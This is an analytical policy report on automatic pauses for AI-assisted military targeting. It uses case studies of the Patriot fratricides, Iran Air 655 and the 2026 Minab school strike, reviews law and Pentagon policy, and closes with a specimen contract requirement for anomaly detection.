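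Surveillance matters even more when only one side pauses. If a unit keeps a drone over a suspected launcher during the pause, the extra footage may show whether the nomination was sound, and the unit can still attack if it was. Without the drone, the unit would have to find the launcher again if it moved before the software restarted.

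## Would a pause have prevented past wrong attacks?

Investigators and reporters have studied some wrong attacks closely enough to show where an automatic pause could have stepped in. Three episodes are useful here: the two friendly aircraft that US Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, and the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The same five questions apply to each:

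1. What went wrong?
2. What signal of the mistake existed before the attack?
3. Could a detector of the time have read it?
4. How much time was left?
5. Who could have resolved the doubt?

Official inquiries explain much of what went wrong in the Patriot and Vincennes cases. Nearly everything known about Minab comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. No published inquiry tested an automatic pause, so any account of what one would have achieved in these cases is conjecture.

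### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, notes that the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment.

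The British inquiry, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, describes how those faults combined. Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Its rules covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending jet could fit them. The inquiry thought the rules should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The battery also sent the jet an electronic challenge and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed without alerting its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two kinds of challenge it could send. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

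The missing reply was a poor signal of the mistake, because a real missile would not have sent a reply either. A better signal was that the battery lacked codes and data links, which software in 2003 could easily have detected before any aircraft appeared. Until the equipment arrived, the software could have blocked the battery from engaging any apparent anti-radiation missile without confirmation from outside the battery.

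The inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, compared with the under ten seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation uses. It also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short hold might therefore have saved the aircraft even if nobody had answered a call. The people best placed to answer were at headquarters or in the aircraft directing air traffic, and one minute left little time to reach them through a relay.

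If the missile had been real, holding fire could have killed the battery's crew. They could have switched off the radar to make themselves harder to hit, but then they could not have seen the ballistic missiles they were there to stop.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Rules that mistook only one of those flights in 10,000 for a missile would still have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army trained its operators to trust it, which made sense against a heavy missile attack but not in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also found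 that Patriot's electronic identification performed very poorly, and said that training exercises had already shown this. The problem was therefore visible long before the war, without an anomaly detector.

### The F/A-18 and the return from standby

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until somebody ordered them to "ready". This was a pause imposed by people rather than software. On 2 April, a Patriot battery brought its launchers to ready and shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

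Paul Scharre gives a detailed account in *Army of None* (2018), for which he interviewed John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied the shootdowns for the US Army. The battery's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile, and the commander ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The crew had to approve any shot at an anti-radiation missile, but the system was set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so it launched two interceptors as soon as the launchers were ready. There was no ballistic missile. Interference between Patriot radars spread out along the road to Baghdad had probably created the false track, and the interceptors homed in on White's jet instead. The Defense Science Board, however, judged that there was too little data to determine the exact causes of the shootdowns.

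According to Scharre, the standby order failed because it stopped only the launchers. The software kept classifying tracks and had an attack ready when the launchers came back online. A rule that launchers always return in manual mode would have prevented the immediate launch, even without an anomaly detector.

The crew would then have had perhaps seconds to decide whether the track was real. Hawley argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot crews trusted the automation too readily and lacked the training to judge when it was wrong, which gives little reason to expect that this crew would have doubted the track.

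A detector would have needed information from outside the battery. US satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, so a missile track with no matching launch would have been suspicious. A neighbouring radar with a different view might also have shown nothing at the track's location. Both sources existed in 2003, but getting their data to the right battery within seconds would have been harder. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", because air defence systems did not reliably share or match their tracks. Battalion headquarters could have resolved the doubt only if it had better information than the battery.

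### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

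Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US investigation, which compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recordings. Just before the launch, crew members thought the aircraft was at 7,800 feet, flying at 455 knots and descending towards them. The recordings showed it at 12,000 feet, flying at 380 knots and climbing. It was inside its assigned airway and sending a civilian transponder code. One operator also reported a military code, which he had probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport, because he had not adjusted his equipment's range setting as the airliner moved.

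Fogarty concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. They had some reason to expect one, because fourteen months earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

Aegis was working correctly, so a useful detector would have had to detect mistakes by Aegis's operators. When somebody labelled the track as hostile and moved to fire, the software could have compared that label with the recorded altitude and transponder code. A 1988 computer could easily have subtracted one altitude from the next to show that the aircraft was climbing. It could not have monitored the mistaken reports, because crew members passed them by voice.

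Roughly three to four minutes passed between the first report of an F-14 and the launch. At 380 knots, the airliner covered about 6.3 nautical miles a minute. Holding fire for another 30 seconds when it was about ten miles away would have let it come about three miles closer. The captain could have resolved the conflict by looking at the altitude readings. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate tracking the same aircraft, could also have resolved it, and had already judged the aircraft to be no threat.

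Even so, it is unclear whether a pause would have changed the outcome. The correct altitude was already available on the ship's consoles, and one officer had warned aloud that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain might also have dismissed the civilian code as a disguise. A blocked launch would have shown him the contradiction when he tried to fire. The large display screens did not do this, and Fogarty recommended making altitude easier to see on them.

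Montgomery criticises policymakers for assuming that human judgment is superior to a machine's performance, and the Vincennes case is good evidence for her criticism. If the crew had relied on Aegis's readings instead of one another's reports, they would have had much less reason to fire.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall between the school and the base was built sometime between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

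US databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Officers at US Central Command created the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a press report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). People other than the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 also looked at the building. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that it went through several reviews without anybody updating the database.

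Reported death tolls range from at least 156 to 182. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives a range of 157 to 168, and the group has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, while Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 had died. Some reports give 168 as the total and others as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. Airwars' count is the easiest to check because it includes names.

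### What is official and what is not

As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, but had said that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base (Airwars, 2026). President Trump has said it is "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was to blame. He has also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

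A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and another site, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's findings are not binding.

The US investigation began in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). An officer from outside Central Command led it and sent the findings to the command in April. Officials now plan to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, although other officials said it had been nearly complete for months.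 Both chambers of Congress have draft bills that would force the report's release.

### The disputed role of AI

Bloomberg's Pentagon sources partly blamed overreliance on Maven. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells Bloomberg's investigation, says the school was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven then listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that human mistakes caused the strike, according to Newser. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked the school or never entered it in the databases.

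In both accounts, the record was wrong before any model used it. They differ over whether staff would have found the error if they had relied less on Maven, and only the unpublished investigation could settle that. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that none of the available reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

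An automatic pause could have helped on either account, because the age of the record would have triggered it whether a person or software had nominated the target.

### A warning without a halt

In the Minab attack, the detector may already have existed, because the warnings that commanders reportedly ignored were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Press accounts imply that the school's record included such a warning, although no published document confirms it. If it did, the platform still lacked a halt that blocked approval until somebody had checked the site.

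An analyst with a recent photograph could have caught the mistake. Commercial images showed finished walls and separate entrances by 2017, and the site operated openly as a school. A civilian-harm specialist might also have caught it, but officials told Bloomberg that none had reviewed the site and that no rule required a review.

A pause that sent the same pictures back to the same office might not have worked. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But imagery from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch, which was already visible in 2018. Either the pictures were older than reported, or too coarse, or the school was visible in them and nobody noticed. The last explanation would fit what Semafor's sources said. A pause would therefore have needed to require a new image or a second analyst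 before anyone could lift it.

The order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time available, but the target did not require a rush. It was a building that could not move, and the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is not the same as responding to an attack with no time to plan.

Checking every old record would still have taken a lot of work. Aydogan cites CNN's report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If this was true of half of the first day's 1,000 targets, and an analyst needed half an hour for each, the checks would have taken 250 staff-hours, or just over three days for ten analysts working eight-hour shifts. That much work seems justified given what happened at Minab, though commanders would also have had to weigh the risk of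 losing surprise.

A blocking pause would probably have prevented the strike if commanders had been unable to waive it, but it might have changed nothing if they could have waived it as easily as they reportedly set aside the warnings.

### The targets that came afterwards

A pause could also have helped after the strike, by delaying attacks on other targets chosen from equally old records. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so about 4,500 of those attacks came after the first day. No public evidence shows whether commanders rechecked the records for those later targets.

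Some evidence suggests that the lessons spread slowly. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that only a handful of officers could see the findings from investigators' interviews, although these might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, a broader review of all the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace that stage, but CNN's sources said the two could have happened at the same time.

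Ruzic argues in his Small Wars Journal article that armed forces should decide beforehand who can suspend AI-assisted targeting and how units will return to manual work. He is writing about faulty models, but his point applies equally to a faulty database that supplies many targets at once.

Palantir has reportedly since changed its software to re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This sounds close to what some Central Command staff already expected Maven to do. Nobody has published how many errors the re-review catches, or whether a flag blocks an attack or only adds another warning.

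### Signals chosen after the event

Each case would have needed a different detector, and each detector would have stopped other attacks too.

| Case | Detector that would have had to exist | What else it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A check that the battery has its data links and identification codes | Shots at any apparent anti-radiation missile until the equipment arrived |
| F/A-18 | A comparison of missile tracks with satellite launch warnings | Shots at any real missile whose launch the satellites missed |
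| Iran Air 655 | A comparison of the "hostile" label with the recorded climb and transponder code | Probably very little, since crews seldom try to fire on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code |
| Minab | An age limit on records that blocks approval | Possibly much of the first day's target list |

These detectors look obvious now because investigators and reporters have already found the signals that mattered. Before the Tornado's last flight, a designer could just as reasonably have worried about sandstorms, tired crews or a worn radar part. Covering every such possibility would have required many separate checks, and their false alarms would have added up.

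The choice of cases is also biased. All of them left a signal that software could in principle have read, which is partly why they seem relevant. By contrast, the vehicle that US forces attacked during the al-Baghdadi raid left no reported signal of this kind. None of the cases includes an urgent attack that was right, so holding fire always looks wise. But the crew of the Stark held fire, and 37 of them died. A general rule to wait whenever a contact was doubtful might have saved Flight 655 but left another ship in the Stark's position undefended. The narrower check in the table would not have paused an attack on the Iraqi jet, because US forces already knew it was a military aircraft.

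A fairer test would fix the detectors and their triggers first, then run them on every case from the same period, including those where nothing went wrong. For Patriot, the test would use the recorded tracks of thousands of friendly flights. For Minab, it would use the whole list of targets for the first day, with the age of each record and any warning attached to it. If 20 of the 1,000 targets carried a warning, analysts could have checked the 20 in about ten staff-hours, and it would mean that commanders ignored a rare alarm. If 600 did, people had probably stopped noticing the warnings, and a pause at the same trigger level would have stopped most of the opening attack.

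## What law and policy require

The law of war requires attackers to stop an attack when they find out that the target is wrong, but no treaty requires them to build software that detects such errors. US policy comes closer to requiring an automatic pause, but it applies to weapons and so excludes most software that only recommends targets.

### Verifying targets and stopping attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to keep civilian harm low. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or has special protection, as hospitals do, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive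 compared with the military advantage.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be suspended only once the problem "becomes apparent", and an automatic pause is one way to suspend it. When the UK ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that this duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Suppose an analyst knows that a barracks has become a clinic but cannot stop the strike. On the British reading, the analyst has no duty to suspend it, and the commander has none until the information arrives. An automatic pause would hold the attack until then.

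The duty to verify targets gives a military a legal reason to use detectors, even though they would make more of its mistakes apparent. Comparing a record's date with an age limit takes very little computing, so a force with a digital target list would struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible. It could more easily argue this about detectors of unfamiliar images, which raised many false alarms in Rainey and colleagues' radar tests.

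The treaty doesn't define "feasible". The UK takes it to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether a lack of time excuses a commander from making checks if the commander chose the fast pace of attacks. If a lack of time were always an excuse, a military could reduce its duties by attacking faster.

Article 57 also has no separate rule for restarting a suspended attack. But someone has to decide to resume it, so the duty to verify applies again. That supports making the software nominate a withdrawn target again instead of reviving the old approval.

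### How much doubt is enough

Two other articles deal with uncertainty. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, they must presume that it isn't.

Neither article gives a number. Christo's score of seven out of ten was not a probability, but if it had been, three in ten people with that score would have been civilians, which many lawyers would call doubt. The UK declared that Article 50 applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. In the invented day of 1,000 nominations, 55% of those above the higher trigger were wrong, and a commander who knew that figure could not deny having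 substantial doubt. Between the two triggers, 9% were wrong, and it is much less clear whether that amounts to substantial doubt.

Legal doubt also differs from what a detector measures, which is how unfamiliar an image is to the software. The detector may flag an image whose contents nobody doubts, and it may pass one in which nobody has identified the people. A commander can treat an alarm as a reason to ask whether there is doubt, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that there is none.

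### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Russia, China and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it did not bind either side in the 2026 war. Israel is not a party either.

Customary law fills part of this gap because it binds states that have not ratified the treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend mistaken attacks are customary in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States criticised the study's methods, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

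The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law contained no such presumption. Since a July 2023 update, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives.

An old entry in a targeting database that lists a school as a military site is also "information available at the time", so it could appear to rebut the presumption of civilian status even if the site became a school years ago. The presumption therefore gives little protection unless somebody also checks how old the information is.

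### The Pentagon's rule for weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), comes closest to requiring a pause. It covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

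The rule was narrower in the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational limits |
| What a weapon does if it can't meet them | Ends the engagement or seeks input from a human operator | Ends the engagement or obtains input from an operator |
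| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons behave this way | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Systems that aren't weapons | No general exclusion | An explicit exclusion |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" is small but useful. Read literally, the 2012 wording would have allowed a weapon to request input, receive no answer and continue, whereas the 2023 wording requires an answer. The standard of proof became weaker, changing from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence", though the new wording more accurately reflects what tests can show.

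The older directive dealt with lost communications more directly. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform had to be designed so that, if it lost its link, it could engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version does not include this requirement, although the general rule about ending the engagement or obtaining input still applies.

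Suppose a weapon circles over a ten-kilometre square looking for rocket launchers, and its commander has limited it to 30 minutes and clear weather. If fog arrives, the 2023 rule requires the weapon to stop or ask a human. But the rule doesn't require either if the software mistakes a school bus for a launcher in clear weather with ten minutes left, because the weapon is still within every limit.

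The directive's policy section doesn't specify an anomaly detector, a trigger level or an acceptable rate of missed errors. The closest passage is the "governable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under this principle, the Pentagon's AI should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle doesn't specify whether the software must halt by itself, how quickly it must halt, or what counts as unintended.

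The directive also requires the armed services to monitor whether changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing. A modified weapon needs a new review if its targets or operating conditions will differ substantially from those that senior officials approved. These checks could catch a model that has moved from desert to city over several months, but they are too slow to catch one on its first day in unfamiliar streets.

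Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that senior review. So are supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks, provided they fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. The stopping rule still applies to both, so a ship's missile defences must end an engagement or get an operator's input if they can't stay within their limits.

Decision-support systems are a much larger gap. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which leaves out most software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it. Such software can put a school on a target list without breaching the directive, and the weapon that later hits the school may have passed every test. The 2020 ethical principles apply to the Pentagon's AI more widely, but they are too general for an engineer to use in deciding when to block an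 approval.

### The revision due in September

On 8 June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline and, if it did, what it changed. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

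Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For pauses, the most important definition is that of a weapon system. It makes little sense to treat software as an ordinary planning tool if it picks a target, chooses a weapon and sends the order while a person only watches.

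### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Such software appears in the Pentagon's latest doctrine on choosing targets, which was approved in April 2026 without an announcement. The document isn't classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the new edition from Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it, and their account appears in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

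The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter on the future anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". Doctrine guides commanders but doesn't by itself change the law or Directive 3000.09, so the chapter's forecast doesn't authorize such systems.

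Other passages are more cautious, warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They call for clear ethical guidelines but don't supply any. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting warns that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. The edition, which also has new material on reducing civilian harm, came out weeks after the Pentagon announced its Minab investigation, but Bloomberg couldn't establish whether the edition reflects lessons from Iran.

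NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg story, includes the official response. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the changes as the result of a multi-year process. A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement doesn't strictly contradict the chapter, which is about the future, but a promise about today's practice gives little assurance about what will happen later.

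Automatic pauses become more important if people become monitors, because nobody will approve each action first. Santoro proposed a similar role for operators, though he also wanted software to help them spot faults. If AI starts the attack, a detector that only displays a warning would depend on the person monitoring the system to notice it in time.

### Proposals in Congress

US law already requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive. A law from December 2024 also requires it to send Congress regular reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither requirement covers wrong target nominations by decision-support systems or how often software pauses.

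The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved new rules in the summer of 2026, but committee approval doesn't create a legal duty. Other proposals include section 1513 of the House defence bill for 2027, the Senate bills S. 4656 and S. 4697, and a text from Senator Chris Coons.

A bill that only required human control would not address the problem in the Minab attack, because people approved it. To require a pause, Congress would have to name decision-support systems in the law and require the Pentagon to block approval when a specified check fails. It could also require reports on overrides, because the rule's effect would depend on how freely commanders could waive the pause.

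Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would reorganise how the military acquires and uses autonomous systems. It would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Only the Senate version contained the provision, and Congress had not settled the final bill when the article appeared in October. A command that tests its own systems would know the conditions in which they are used well, but it would also have a reason to pass the systems.

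### Allied rules and principles

Several allied documents repeat the "governable" idea. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, uses nearly the same words. It presents these abilities as a safeguard against failures in military AI generally, so it also covers software that only recommends targets. Neither document is legally binding.

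The UK has gone further in assigning responsibility. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI, is binding within the ministry and covers AI throughout defence. It requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI ethics in their organisations, and teams to assess the risks of each system. Teams choose the safeguards, so a British team can decide whether its targeting software needs an automatic pause.

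| Rule | Whom it binds | Decision-support systems | Closest requirement to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | States that have ratified it | Covers attacks however people plan them | Cancel or suspend once a mistake is apparent |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Mostly excludes them | Stop or ask when a weapon can't meet its limits |
| NATO principles and Political Declaration | Nobody, legally | Include them | Ability to detect unintended consequences and deactivate systems |
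| JSP 936 | The UK's defence ministry | Includes them | Safeguards that follow from a risk assessment |

The two rules that most clearly require stopping an attack do the least to ensure that software detects the mistake. The principles mention detection and cover more software, but they are not legally binding.

### The talks in Geneva

A new treaty could combine a duty to halt attacks with a duty to detect anomalies. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

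The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), includes a measure close to an automatic pause. Under this measure, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft would also limit the changes a weapon may make to its own mission without human involvement, and would require states to investigate and report internally on incidents that may have broken the law.

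Even so, the measure does not require an anomaly detector. A weapon that switched itself off after an hour would satisfy it, and so would one with a remote off switch. The draft also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Like the Pentagon's directive, it would therefore not cover software such as Maven as long as a person gives the order to attack.

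The deactivation measure was still in the text on 1 September 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September. The group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the UN's record of the meeting.

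IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that consensus came only after the United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record its view that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

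A review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention requires consensus, so a single state can block a stronger outcome.

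The experts can still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In October, 163 states had backed such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. These states could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors, but a treaty would not bind the United States and Russia, which have two of the most advanced programmes, unless they joined.

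### The case for speed and its critics

The Pentagon argues that if opponents use AI to find and fire at targets within seconds, a force that waits for human approval may lose its ships or launchers before approval comes. This argument is most convincing for missile defence and much less so for attacks on a building that has stood for 30 years.

The department also argues that AI can make targeting more careful. The April doctrine suggests that software could quickly compare data from several sources to confirm its accuracy. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might fix some current problems, for instance by checking a target against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person. Such a check might have found the school at Minab, and human staff could not run it on every target with as little effort.

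Pressure to field systems quickly is increasing. On 30 September, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered officials to plan a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, National Law Review reports. The order includes a new procurement process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires (artillery and similar weapons) by its 2028 budget year.

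Critics reply that the technology isn't ready and that some decisions should stay with people even if it were. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon used in the Iran war, has said that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's insistence on that point, and on a human making the final decision to use force, led to a dispute with the Pentagon. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", an objection that would remain even if the software improved. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

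An automatic pause would meet only part of this criticism, because it could make a weapon's failures less dangerous but wouldn't satisfy anyone who believes that a machine should never choose whom to kill. It doesn't have to conflict with the case for speed, since it would delay only the attacks that a detector flags. The automated comparison that interests the Pentagon could do the detecting, but none of the passages Bloomberg quotes from the doctrine requires an attack to wait when the comparison finds a conflict.

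## Writing the pause into contracts and testing it

No law clearly requires targeting software to pause on anomalies, so a military that wants this has to ask for it in the contract. A clause that read only "the system shall pause on anomalies" would achieve little, because a supplier could comply with software that paused once a year or on every nomination.

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, sought to make promises about military autonomy in general less vague. They drew 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents and worded each one so that a buyer could turn it into a "shall" statement that testers could check. They also wanted the Pentagon to make such safeguards a key performance parameter, a feature so important that missing it can put the whole programme under review.

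### A specimen requirement

The requirement below is an invented example for a decision-support system. Its detection and false-alarm figures match the lower trigger in the hypothetical day of 1,000 nominations.

| Item | SPECIMEN: the system shall... | It passes if... |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Pause a nomination if a record exceeds its age limit, two sources conflict about a building's use, a listed protected site is too close for the chosen weapon, or an image's anomaly score reaches the trigger. Pause all nominations if the detector stops running or the model version is not on the government's approved list. | Testers can produce each signal separately and get the right pause |
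| Minimum detection | Catch every fault in dates, sources, distances, versions and detector heartbeats, and at least 80% of wrong nominations that result from unfamiliar images | It misses none of 300 varied faults of each kind, and catches at least 87 of 100 wrong nominations in each type of terrain |
| Maximum false alarms | Cause no more than 50 false alarms a day at 1,000 nominations a day, counting all signals together | The average over ten recorded days is 50 or fewer |
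| Time to halt | Lock the approval function and outgoing orders within two seconds of receiving the data that reveal the anomaly | Every trial meets the limit, including trials at 5,000 nominations a day |
| Safe state | Keep the evidence and no-strike markings visible, and freeze the weapon choice, aircraft and draft orders until a reset | No order leaves during a 24-hour pause, even if testers restart the computer |
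| Alert | Give the person responsible for that signal the reason, the evidence for and against the target, the time left and the options, and call a deputy after five minutes without an answer | Nine in ten reviewers can explain the pause from the alert alone |
| Reset | Accept a reset only from the people the government has named, and give the supplier no means of changing or lifting a trigger | Testers try with every other type of account, including the supplier's, and fail |
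| Log | Record the signal, score, software versions, times, names, evidence opened and decision, in a format the government may use and share | An outside team can reconstruct 20 pauses from the log alone |

The contract has to set limits on both detection and false alarms, because software that paused every nomination would catch every error. It also has to state the workload at which the false-alarm limit applies. At 5,000 nominations a day, the same detector would raise about 245 false alarms.

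The time limit starts when the data arrives. If it started when the detector raised an alarm, a detector that took ten minutes to flag an expired record could still pass.

To pass the test, a detector must catch 87 of 100 errors. The pass mark is higher than the 80% requirement because a detector that falls short of the requirement could still catch 80 by chance. A detector with a true catch rate of 80% would catch 87 or more about 5% of the time. Good suppliers can also fail at this higher mark, since a detector with a true rate of 90% would fail about one test in eight.

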